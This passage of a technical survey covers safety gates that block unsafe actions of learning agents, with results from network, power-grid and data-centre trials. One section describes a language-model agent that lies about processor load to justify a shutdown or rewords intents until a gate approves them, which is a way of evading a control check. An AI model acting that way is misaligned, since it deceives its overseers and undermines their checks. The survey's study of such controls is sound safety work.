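If the risk per action, p, is 0.1%, the total risk is about 63% over 1,000 actions and 99.995% over 10,000. An antenna agent that acts every five minutes takes 1,000 actions in three and a half days and 10,000 in five weeks. Keeping the total risk below 1% over five weeks would require a risk per action of about one in a million.

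These figures assume that every action carries the full permitted risk, and most actions in a real system would carry less. If the risks are not independent, the chance of a violation can be lower, because one fault may account for many of the dangerous moments. In either case the chance cannot exceed n times p, so an operator who has only a limit per action should plan for that maximum.

Heck and colleagues found that a popular type of probabilistic gate can miss risk that builds up over many actions. The gate compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it raises the chance of harm by more than a set margin. In a simulated power-management task with a total risk limit of 1%, an agent with this gate had a 47.9% chance of ending in a bad state, the same as without a gate, because no single action raised the risk enough to be blocked.

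### What a gate can promise about total risk

Heck and colleagues proved that no gate can always keep the total risk within a limit and also allow every agent that respects that limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a system to state A or state B, and each state offers a harmless action and one that always causes an outage. The operator accepts a 50% chance of an outage. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one state is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both is certain to cause an outage. When an agent proposes the harmful action in A, the gate cannot distinguish between these two kinds of agent, because it never observes what the agent would have done in B. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have acted harmlessly in B. If it approves the harmful action in both states, it allows the second kind of agent to exceed the limit.

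The gate therefore has to give up some permitted behaviour. Heck and colleagues built one that at first allows only the safest actions. After each run of the task, it reviews the choices it refused and permits one if the total risk would stay within the limit even for an agent that used every permission. The benefit varies greatly by task. In the power-management task, the gate kept the risk to 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, compared with 77% for a gate that accepts no risk. In the grid with the pit, with a limit of 10%, it allowed 20% instead of 2%. The order in which the gate grants permissions also matters, since a useless permission granted early can use up risk that a useful one needs.

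This guarantee requires the gate to have the exact probability of every outcome in advance. The limit also applies to a single run of the task, so over 100 runs at 1% each, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. A network that operates all year has no natural end to a run, so its operator would have to choose a period and set the limit for that period.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remove the first condition, but their gate allows some chance of a violation. It gives the agent a violation budget, the chance of a violation that it may still use up. With a budget of 1%, an action that has a 0.4% chance of an immediate violation leaves about 0.6% for the rest of the run. Ten actions at 0.1% would use up nearly all of the original 1%, and the agent would then have to stick to actions without risk. They proved that an agent that has stayed within its budget always has a way to keep within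 it, which is premise 4 for probabilistic gates.

Researchers estimate the probabilities by sampling each action many times and computing a range that is likely to contain the true value. A robust gate then assumes the worst value in each range. In simulations that included a media-streaming task, this kept the share of safe runs above the required level, while a gate that used the best single estimate often failed when samples were scarce. Each test used only 15 runs, which is too few to measure a small risk, so the proof is better evidence than the experiment. When there were too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no gate could meet the limit and the agent could not start.

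The proof holds only if all the ranges contain the true values, and the experiments set the overall confidence in this at 95%. It also needs either a list of which states can follow which or a known minimum probability for any possible event, because otherwise no number of samples can show that an event is impossible. The number of samples is also a serious obstacle. If an action causes no outage in 1,000 trials, its true risk could still be about 0.3%, and confirming a risk as low as one in a million would take about 3 million trials. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew up to 20,000 samples for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which was possible because they used a simulator. On a live system, the gate is meant to prevent those dangerous trials.

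*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and updates the gate as data comes in. Suppose the limit is 20% and the data so far puts an action's risk somewhere between 10% and 30%. A robust gate goes by the 30% and refuses the action, so it never gathers the data that might show the risk is under the limit. An optimistic gate goes by the 10% and allows the action, which produces the data but may expose the system to a 30% risk. For an exploring agent, only more data can remove this choice between premise 4 or 5 and the safety of the system.

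Their gate also looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the risk the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up as described above. If no action is safe enough, it allows any action whose chance of staying safe is close to the best available. This always leaves the agent an allowed action, but it relaxes the limit. In the server hall at 27 °C with the fans on low, a breach is certain whatever the agent does. All three fan levels have zero chance of avoiding it, so the rule would allow low again. An operator who uses such a fallback should also rank the options by how far and for how long they exceed the limit.

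### Forecasts for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can take so many different actions that nobody can list the outcomes in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore learn to forecast outcomes from recordings of the agent at work. Their example is a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Each action is harmless by itself, but the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

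ProbGuard describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another in recordings. In 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, the robot turned the stove on, so the model gives that change a probability of 17%. From these probabilities, it computes the chance that the robot will never reach the forbidden combination. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the task or adds a warning to the agent's instructions. Only stopping the task works as a gate, because the agent can carry on after a warning.

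Without ProbGuard, an agent doing simulated household tasks behaved unsafely in 40.6% of them and completed 59.4%. Stopping the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6% of tasks, but it completed only 10.4%. With warnings at the same threshold instead, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of tasks and completed 47.7%. An agent that rarely finishes its tasks will also learn little from them, which is a problem for premise 5.

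Wang and colleagues also tested the forecasts on a driving simulator. At a threshold of 30%, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation before it happened. The earliest warning came 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. Raising the threshold to 50% made some warnings earlier but caused false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and a threshold of 70% caused them on every safe drive.

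The models came from only 30 recordings for each scenario. By the team's calculation, a statistical guarantee would take at least 185 recordings for driving and 530 for household tasks, and in some cases 100,000. The forecast also assumes that the future depends only on the facts in the current description. If the description left out how long the robot had been out of the kitchen, the forecast would be the same whether it had just left or had been gone for nine minutes.

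Another problem is that ProbGuard's forecasts go out of date when an agent that is still learning changes its policy. ProbGuard's probabilities depend on the agent's behavior as well as the house, and it does not update them once the agent is running. The probabilistic gates in the earlier examples avoid this problem because they model what each action does to the system, without assuming which action the agent will choose.

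## How refusals change what the agent learns

Premise 5 is that the agent can still learn what it needs. An agent learns from the result of each action it proposes, and after a refusal that result comes partly from the gate. Two design choices therefore affect what the agent learns: what the gate does in place of a disallowed action, and which action the training data links to the result.

### Replacement, projection and masking

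Krasowski and colleagues sort gates for learning agents into three kinds. In replacement, the gate carries out allowed actions as they are and swaps any other for a substitute. If a is the agent's proposal, φ(s, a) is the safety check from the previous section and a^φ is the action that actually runs, then

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

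The function ψ picks the substitute, which can be a random allowed action or a fixed fail-safe one. He and Yu's gates amount to replacement with "do nothing" as the substitute.

Projection stays closer to what the agent proposed. The gate runs the allowed action nearest to the proposal:

$$a^{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \; \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

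Masking happens before the agent chooses. The gate works out which actions are allowed, and the agent picks only among those. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses a in state s, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Take the server hall from the previous section at 26 °C with the fans on low, where the gate refuses low and allows medium and high. Suppose the agent's policy would choose low 60% of the time, medium 30% and high 10%. The fans then run at each level with these probabilities:

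| Method | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Replacement, random substitute | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement, fail-safe substitute (high) | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Masking | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Random replacement splits the 0.6 probability of low evenly between the two allowed levels, medium and high. Projection gives all of it to medium, the level closest to low in its effect on the temperature. Masking divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so medium stays three times as likely as high.

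These differences determine which actions the agent tries. Random replacement runs high four times as often as the agent's own policy would, which adds exploration but makes it harder for the agent to stick to what works. Projection concentrates the agent's experience at the edge of the allowed range, where equipment may also wear faster. Masking preserves the agent's preferences among the allowed actions.

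The methods also need different information. Masking requires the gate to check every action in advance, which is quick for three fan levels but impossible for an agent that can write any cloud command. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own masking method, which works only if the allowed range is a box with the same centre as the full range. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions. Fan speeds have an obvious one, but there is no natural distance between restarting a server and deleting a database. Replacement needs only one allowed action, so it is the easiest fit for a gate that receives many kinds of intent.

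### Four ways to record a refused step

The training data records the state, action, reward and next state after each step. Suppose the agent proposes "low", the gate runs "medium" instead, and the electricity used lowers the reward by 2 points. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record this step. In this example, the penalty for a refusal is 1 point.

| Method | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
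|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Low | −2 |
| Proposed action with penalty | Low | −3 |
| Executed action | Medium | −2 |
| Both | Low, and separately medium | −3, and separately −2 |

Although the fans never ran on low, the first record accurately describes the environment with the gate in place, where proposing low leads to medium fans and a cost of 2. The record also gives the agent no reason to stop proposing low.

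The best record depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improve the policy using data that the current policy produced. If the record shows medium when the policy chose low, the data no longer matches the policy, and the algorithm's updates will be wrong. On-policy algorithms should therefore learn from the proposed action, with or without a penalty. Off-policy algorithms, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, can learn from actions that something else chose, so the executed action suits them better. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible and the executed action only for off-policy algorithms.

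### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone could move in only two dimensions. They used DQN, SAC, TD3 and two versions of PPO, one choosing from a continuous range of actions and one from a fixed list. They trained each agent for 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the drone, and repeated every configuration with ten random seeds. All the gates used the same safe set.

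No gated agent broke a limit. On the drone task, continuous PPO, SAC and TD3 without a gate still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training. The version of PPO with a fixed list of actions had no violations.

The table shows the average reward of four of the algorithms over 30 test flights after training, with the gate still on. Rewards closer to zero are better. The percentages show how often the gate changed the agent's action. The replacement gate substituted random actions.

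| Algorithm | No gate | Replacement | Replacement, penalty | Projection | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |

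Krasowski and colleagues concluded that replacement performed best on average and that a penalty improved performance further. The table supports the first conclusion, except for continuous PPO without a penalty. The benefit of the penalty was less consistent, as it helped PPO in three of four cases but made little difference to TD3 and SAC. Masking did well with TD3 (−0.16) and badly with continuous PPO (−0.43).

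The results also support the advice on which action to record. When PPO learned from the executed action, its reward fell to between −0.42 and −0.44, and the gate still changed 68% to 86% of its actions after training. With a replacement gate, TD3 and SAC did about as well learning from the executed action as from the other records.

Both tasks require the agent to hold something steady, so the best behaviour probably lies well inside the limits, where a gate would rarely refuse it. A cooling plant that saves the most electricity when it runs just below its temperature limit would be a harder test of premise 5.

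### When different proposals have the same result

Projection can hide from the agent how far its proposal was from a safe action. Suppose a battery may charge at no more than 3 kW. The gate changes proposals of 4 kW and 10 kW to 3 kW. Both earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 4 kW was nearly right and 10 kW was far off. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

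Its effect depends on where the designer puts the gate. One option is to treat the gate as part of the environment. The agent then has a critic, a network that estimates the value of each proposal, and the critic must discover from experience that every proposal above 3 kW is worth the same. The other option is to build the gate into the policy, so that the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For the battery, the executed action is

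$$u^{\varphi} = \min(u, 3)$$

and its slope is zero wherever the proposal u is above 3. The learning rule multiplies by this slope, so a proposal above the limit gives the policy no signal to change.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same whether the gate is inside or outside the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the gate was inside the policy, but with suitable corrections that setup could match or beat the other.

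The usual correction for a gate in the environment is a penalty proportional to the size of the change:

$$r' = r - w\,|u - u^{\varphi}|$$

With w at 1, the agent loses 1 point for proposing 4 kW and 7 points for proposing 10 kW, so it can learn in which direction the limit lies. A constant penalty would be the same for both proposals. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none, and that experiments on real drones confirmed this.

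*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), the source of those drone experiments, found that adding a gate only after training often makes a controller perform worse, because the controller has not learned to account for it. One symptom is chattering, in which the controller repeatedly proposes a disallowed action, the gate overrides it each time, and the system jerks back and forth. Training with the gate in place lets the controller adapt.

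A gate that checks intents will normally count as part of the environment, because it runs as a separate service and the agent has no copy of its rules to calculate with. Aliasing does less harm in this arrangement. Where actions are numbers, it is easy to add a penalty proportional to the difference between the proposed action and the one that ran, because the gate's log holds both. For an intent such as deleting a database, the operator would have to choose the size of the penalty.

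### Whether a gate lowers the best possible result

A gate could slow learning without changing the agent's final performance, or it could keep the agent from ever finding the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect gate does not lower final performance. In that paper, a perfect gate runs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged, and an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set.

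The proof treats the gate as part of the environment. If P gives the probabilities of the next state and r the reward, the agent experiences

$$P_{\varphi}(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, a^{\varphi}), \qquad r_{\varphi}(s,a) = r(s, a^{\varphi})$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes will converge here too. The best result behind the gate also equals the best result of any safe policy. The gate never changes a safe policy's actions, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the gate, and the best result behind the gate is at least as good. Conversely, any policy behind the gate only ever runs safe actions, so a safe policy could earn the same reward by choosing those actions directly.

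The theorem applies only if the gate stays the same throughout training, remains in place afterwards, and permits everything safe. A gate with a cautious model blocks some safe actions, so an agent behind it can at best learn the best policy the gate permits. If the server hall's gate blocks low fan speeds at 25 °C to allow for bursts of computing that never come, the agent will never learn to save electricity by running the fans slowly at that temperature. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

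They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. One gate used a neural network to judge whether the car was still safe, which reduced crashes but did not eliminate them. The car never crashed with the other gate, which simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre and overrode the agent unless the simulation ended with the car in a known safe state, such as a standstill.

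Agents with either gate had final scores at least as high as agents without one. The simulating gate also made learning much faster on the circling task. That task rewards the car for going fast near the wall, so an agent without a gate loses a lot of its training to crashes. The gate made less difference on the other task, where the shortest path to the goal was often clear.

### Gates with and without a good model

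The lava experiment in the previous section used Tempest, a program that calculates a gate from a model of the environment and a written limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a second experiment, in which an agent had to cross a grid while another character patrolled it. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 if the character caught it and lost 0.01 for each step. The gate masked every action that could lead to capture if the character always made the worst possible move for the agent.

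In results averaged over five runs, the gated agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. The agent without a gate never learned to avoid the character well, and its reward stayed low. Refusals made learning easier here because the agent only had to find the route, not learn the dangers by getting caught. But the gate's model matched the grid exactly, since the software generated both from the same description.

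Brorholt and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the gate starts with information only about which states can follow which. They compared gates on five simulated tasks and repeated each run 100 times. In the task they call gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in, and the later checkpoints are riskier. The table shows how the final policies performed.

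| Gate | Reward | Chance of an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Knows the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Estimates the probabilities during training | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The two gates were about equally safe, but the agent behind the estimating gate earned less than half as much reward. A cautious gate lowers reward because it refuses actions it has little data on and so never gathers more.

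How far the gate looks ahead also affects this trade-off. On the gravity task, with an estimating gate that looked 6 steps ahead, the agent earned a reward of 24.61 but had a 47.1% chance of an unsafe run. With a 200-step lookahead, the chance fell to 1.5% and the reward to 1.24. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. Gates that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of its runs ended badly, as many as with no gate.

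A cautious gate can make the final policy less safe. In a task about avoiding a collision between two aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early. The gate had plenty of data on that route and little on the alternatives, so a cautious gate kept the agent on it even though a safer route might have existed. A more optimistic gate gave the agent more freedom to explore other routes.

Brorholt and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent ignore the gate when it explores. On 5% of steps, it picks at random from all actions, including those the gate would refuse. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new, and in two of the five tasks it missed better routes. An antenna agent that decides every five minutes would take about 14 unchecked actions a day. That is acceptable in their simulations, but on a live system it would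 violate premise 1 to preserve premise 5.

Updating the gate during training creates another problem because the agent has to adapt to different refusals. In several tasks, the reward dropped after an update and then recovered. On the gravity task, updating every 2,000 runs instead of every 250 raised the final reward from −2.32 to 12.92, but it also raised the chance of an unsafe run from zero to 8.2%. On a task about avoiding sinkholes, however, more frequent updates gave the higher reward. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't help choose the interval because it assumes that the gate never changes.

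### Dependence on the gate

An agent that has always had a gate may not be safe without it. If the training data records only the proposed action, low and medium fan speeds look equally good at 26 °C, because the gate replaces low with medium. The agent could then still choose low after the gate is removed, and the hall would overheat.

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) measured this effect on the power supply of a simulated house with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. The simulation used real measurements of solar power and demand. Every minute, the agent decided how much to charge or discharge the batteries and how much power to buy or sell. Besides the ordinary limits on the equipment, the batteries had to hold enough energy to run the house for an hour if the grid failed. The gate replaced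 any proposal that would break a limit with the nearest one that would not.

One agent trained behind the full gate, and a second trained behind a gate without the grid-failure rule. The second agent received an extra penalty in proportion to how far it broke that rule. The first agent then ran for 50 simulated days, both with the full gate and with the grid-failure check switched off. The other checks stayed on throughout.

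| Controller | Largest shortfall in stored energy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the full gate | 0.00000006 kWh | 122.69 |
| Trained with the full gate, run without the grid-failure check | 0.40 kWh | 121.39 |
| Trained and run without the grid-failure check | 0.67 kWh | 114.34 |

The first shortfall is effectively zero and comes from rounding in the software that computes the projection. Switching off one check raised it to 0.40 kWh, enough to run a 400-watt load for an hour. The agent had therefore not fully learned the rule the gate had enforced, but it had learned part of it, since its worst shortfall was smaller than that of the agent trained without the check. Eichelbeck and colleagues report only the largest shortfall, so it is unclear how often the batteries ran low. Keeping to the rule also cost about 7% more per day than ignoring it.

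Both agents developed this dependence despite training with a penalty proportional to each correction. The study had no agent trained without the penalty, so it cannot show whether the penalty reduced the dependence. The drone benchmark gives indirect evidence that a penalty helps, since it measured how often trained agents still needed correcting. When corrections replaced the agent's action with a fail-safe one, adding a penalty cut the share of corrected actions from 41% to 1% for PPO with a fixed list of actions, from 27% to 8% for continuous PPO and from 17% to 4% for SAC. For TD3 it stayed at 5%. If corrections stopped, even a 1% share would mean about three uncorrected actions a day for an agent that acts every five minutes.

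Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent may find unintended ways to avoid a penalty, or may learn the wrong goal from it. A penalty also teaches the agent to avoid harmless actions that an overcautious gate refuses. If the operator later relaxes the rule, the agent may keep avoiding those actions until it tries them again while exploring.

Operators should treat the policy and the gate as one system. Oh and colleagues recommend using the same gate during training and when running the policy afterwards. An operator who drops a rule, or moves the policy to a site with different rules, should expect new behaviour and test for it.

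### Refusals as text

For the agents in these experiments, a refusal was a different outcome or a lower reward. An agent built on a language model can also read the refusal message. If the gate returns a message that the owner of a record changed it within the past hour, the agent can respond immediately, without further training, by waiting, choosing another target or giving up the task. It could also keep rewording the intent until the gate approves a version.

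Operators therefore have to decide how much a refusal should reveal. A detailed message helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also shows how to get past the check. In He and Yu's example, an agent falsely claims high processor load to justify a shutdown. If the refusal included the true figure, the agent could submit the same shutdown again with "low utilisation" as the reason. The new reason would be true, so the check on justifications would pass it.

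The household tests of ProbGuard in the previous section give some evidence that agents respond to such text. Warnings alone made the agent much safer, though it finished fewer tasks. But the agent received these warnings before acting, not as refusals, and it did not train on them.

The results for conventional agents suggest problems that could arise if a language model trains on refusals. If the model's reward depends only on finishing the task, a refusal does not lower the reward as long as the model finishes in the end, much as when the record holds only the proposed action. The model would then have little reason to stop proposing disallowed changes. A penalty for each refusal would give it a reason, but the model might respond by writing intents that look harmless to the gate, or by not proposing useful changes that come close to a limit. These are conjectures, since none of the experiments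 trained a language model. Their agents chose from a short list of actions or a few numerical settings, and could not explain or rephrase their proposals.

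## What trials in networks, power grids and data centres found

The previous sections showed what a gate can do for pendulums, drones and small grids whose behaviour is known exactly. Researchers have also put gates in front of agents that control mobile networks, power grids and cooling plants, mostly in simulation. Nobody knows exactly how working systems of these kinds behave.

### Ericsson's antennas

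The Ericsson study of antenna tilt is the closest early match to intent-based gating, because its limits come from an operator intent. Nikou and colleagues simulated a city network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 phones in random positions. The agent set the tilt of each cell separately, between 1 and 16 degrees. The gate works in five steps:

1. An engineer chooses an operator intent written in linear temporal logic. One asks that signal clarity, coverage and quality never deteriorate together, although its formula demands more than that sentence does.
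2. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a chart that tracks whether a sequence of events still satisfies it.
3. The agent trains in the simulator, and a program builds a model from the records. It keeps only the measurements that matter to the operator intent, sorts each into a few bands, such as high and low, and estimates how likely each tilt is to move a cell from one band to another.
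4. A model checker, which searches the paths through a model, finds the ones that violate the operator intent.
5. From then on, the gate blocks any action with a 10% chance of leading to such a path.

With the gate on, the share of safe states under the first operator intent rose from 76% to 81.6%. Under a second intent, about overshooting into neighbouring cells, unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control* (Nikou, Orlić and colleagues, 2021), a short demonstration paper, lists those counts beside a 68% gain in reward. The full paper reports that gain for the first intent, so it is unclear which test the counts come from. In either case, more than 60% of the unsafe states remained.

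The 10% threshold explains part of this. An action with a 9% chance of leading to a violation passes the gate, and ten such actions in a row have a 61% chance of causing at least one violation if the risks are independent. Nikou and colleagues point out that the gate could block every action with any risk. As the slippery grid showed, such a gate may leave the agent very few actions to take.

The model is also coarse. A cell that barely counts as having high coverage falls in the same band as one with plenty to spare, but one more step of tilt may push only the first into low coverage. Leaving out measurements adds to the error, and Nikou and colleagues leave the question of how much this reduces accuracy to future work.

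Two further causes are likely. Each cell's agent acts separately, but a cell's quality depends partly on interference from its neighbours, so a change in a neighbour's tilt can make a cell unsafe even when its own agent does nothing. Also, a gate that only blocks actions cannot repair a state that is already bad, so a cell with poor coverage that needs four steps of tilt to recover stays unsafe for several steps. The results do not show how much each cause contributed.

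The reward rose by 68.5% under the first operator intent, from 24,704 to 41,623. The reward and the limits both favour good coverage and quality, so a gate that kept the agent away from poor coverage also steered it towards higher reward. Safety cost money where the limits and the reward conflicted, as in the house whose batteries had to hold a reserve.

The gate's model also came from an agent that had already explored the simulator without this gate, which would be the dangerous step on a live network.

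An earlier Ericsson design used the gate from the start of training. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020), Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues call an action safe if it does at least as well as an existing controller that performs acceptably. The agent and the existing controller each propose a tilt. A neural network predicts the coverage, capacity and quality each would produce, and the gate carries out the proposal with the better prediction.

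In a simulated network of the same size, an agent without the gate began with much worse reward and coverage than the existing controller. With the gate, the agent stayed close to the existing controller from the start and soon did slightly better. The prediction network worked about as well when trained on a real network's records as on simulated data, so an operator might be able to build this gate without risky trials. But the gate favours tilts that the prediction network predicts will work, so a good tilt may never be tried if its predicted performance is too low.

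### A power grid with a one-step gate

Line loading is the current in a power line as a fraction of what the line can carry without overheating, so it should stay at or below 1. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a gate in Grid2Op, a simulator that researchers use for grid-control competitions. The agent could disconnect one line or do nothing. The gate simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would overload.

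Malik trained the agents by reinforcement learning on a small grid, then tested them with the gate applied and no further learning. In the hardest test, a line failed at the start of each run. The table gives averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Refusals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Agent with gate | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
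| Two-level agent with gate | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The gate tripled the time the grid survived, but the peak loading still averaged 14% above the limit. When a line fails, its current shifts to the others whatever the agent does. If this overloads one of them, disconnecting another line will often make things worse, and doing nothing leaves the overload in place. Premise 4 fails here because the gate can refuse every proposal and still have no safe action to offer. Malik notes that some overloads take more than one step to develop, so a longer forecast might help in those cases.

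The two-level agent, which first chooses a broad goal for the layout of the grid, did far better. The gate refused only about one of its proposals every four runs, so the agent itself probably accounts for most of the improvement. Malik's outage test did not include a two-level agent without a gate, which would have confirmed or ruled this out. On a larger grid without forced outages, an ordinary agent without a gate survived all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.88. With a gate added, the ordinary agent's peak loading was 0.91.

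Malik says the safety of this design does not depend on the quality of the agent's policy. The outage test contradicts this, because peak loading was 1.14 with one agent and 0.85 with the other. The paper also reads like a draft. It gives the gate's threshold as 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and it still contains a reminder to replace two figures.

### Two gates for computer networks

In *Learning Not to Optimize*, Zhang, Aggarwal and Lan (2026) study how to fulfil an operator intent, such as a request for a new service with a maximum delay. The agent decides which machines run the service's tasks, how traffic travels between them and how much capacity each task gets. A generator first produces up to 512 candidate plans. The gate then removes plans that break a limit, merges equivalent plans and drops plans that are clearly worse than another. The agent ranks only the remaining plans.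 This form of masking ran both during and after training.

The gate calculates how far each plan would exceed each capacity, delay or reliability limit and combines the results into one score, with zero meaning that the plan meets every limit. In simulated networks of 124 to 128 machines, plans chosen by an agent that learned from penalties had an average violation score of 0.291, compared with 0.191 with the gate. In two of the four kinds of test, the score was 0.187 with the full method and 0.276 when only the check on limits was removed, so the check accounted for most of the reduction.

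A score of 0.191 still means that some chosen plans broke a limit, because the first check tolerates small errors. A second check therefore recalculates every limit exactly before a plan takes effect, and repairs or rejects any plan that fails. If no plan passes, the system can turn the request away, which keeps an allowed action available but means refusing a customer. Because of the second check, the published scores describe proposed plans, not damage. In smaller tests, where Zhang and colleagues could calculate the best answer, the gate kept about 91% of the near-best plans. The agent can never choose the others, however long it trains.

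The other gate protects the controller, the central program that tells switches how to forward traffic in a software-defined network. Blocking an attack means installing new rules on the switches, and too many new rules can overwhelm the controller. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) gave each switch its own agent, which could allow, slow, drop or quarantine traffic, copy it for inspection, or raise an alert.

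When the controller has a long backlog, the gate blocks the actions that burden it most and substitutes the closest permitted one. For example, it might replace quarantining traffic with slowing it down, which still hinders the attacker. In one recorded case, the backlog had reached 41 jobs, the gate replaced dropping traffic with slowing it, and the backlog fell to 39. The agents learned with the gate in place, in an emulated network that ran real network software on virtual switches on a single computer.

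The limits also changed. Periodically, a group of language models reviewed the network's recent performance and proposed new thresholds, penalties or forbidden actions. Ordinary code then tested each proposal under simulated attacks and kept the old limits unless the new ones passed. Eleven of the 25 proposals passed. Seven of the 14 rejected proposals violated a hard safety condition, which is a good reason not to let a language model set limits unchecked.

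Severe controller overloads fell from 11.6% of runs to 2.3%. Jamshidi and colleagues credit the revised limits, so this is evidence for better rules more than for having a gate at all. The defences also affected legitimate traffic. The disruption score, the share of harmless traffic that they slowed, dropped or quarantined, averaged 28.9, presumably a percentage.

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that checks a mobile-network agent after training. Operators state rules in logic, such as never scheduling users from a certain group. When the method overrides an action, it picks a replacement from actions the agent has already taken in similar situations. This raised the median total reward by 12%, but the replacements are never new actions, so the method suits an agent that has finished exploring.

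### Three hours of random settings at Google

Researchers have let agents explore on live cooling equipment. In 2018, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, described a trial on a server floor in a large Google data centre. The controller set the fan speed and water valve of dozens of cooling units every 30 seconds. It started with a model that predicted these settings would have no effect, and learned by changing them at random for three hours.

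The limits applied to the settings. If u is a fan speed or valve position, v a random change of at most Δ in either direction, and the allowed range runs from u_min to u_max, then the next setting is

$$u[t+1] = \max(u_{\min}, \min(u_{\max},\; u[t] + v))$$

Suppose a fan may run at 40% to 90% of full speed. If it is at 88% and the random change is +4 points, it goes to 90%. This is projection, which needs no forecast. The range came from past operation, and the cap on each change protected the hardware from sudden jumps. No rule checked the temperature before a random change. Exploration was therefore safe only if the ranges were narrow enough that no likely combination of settings would overheat the servers.

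After exploring, the controller used its learned model to plan ahead and aim for a target temperature and air pressure. Lazic and colleagues compared three models, each of which controlled cooling on the floor for about a day. The cost in the table combines fan power and water use, and includes only periods when conditions were close to target.

| Data the model learned from | Cost | Share of readings close to target |
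|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| A week of the old controllers' records | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| 3 hours of the controller's own best guesses | 140.4 | 87.9% |

Data from three hours of exploration worked better than 56 times as much ordinary data. This is the best direct evidence that exploring a live system is useful. The old controllers kept conditions so steady that their records showed little about what would happen if anyone changed a setting. "Close to target" meant within 0.25 °C for temperature and a similarly narrow band for pressure, so the other 14% of readings in the first row were not necessarily breaches. Those readings could be too cold or too warm, and they come from the day of control, not the three hours of exploration.

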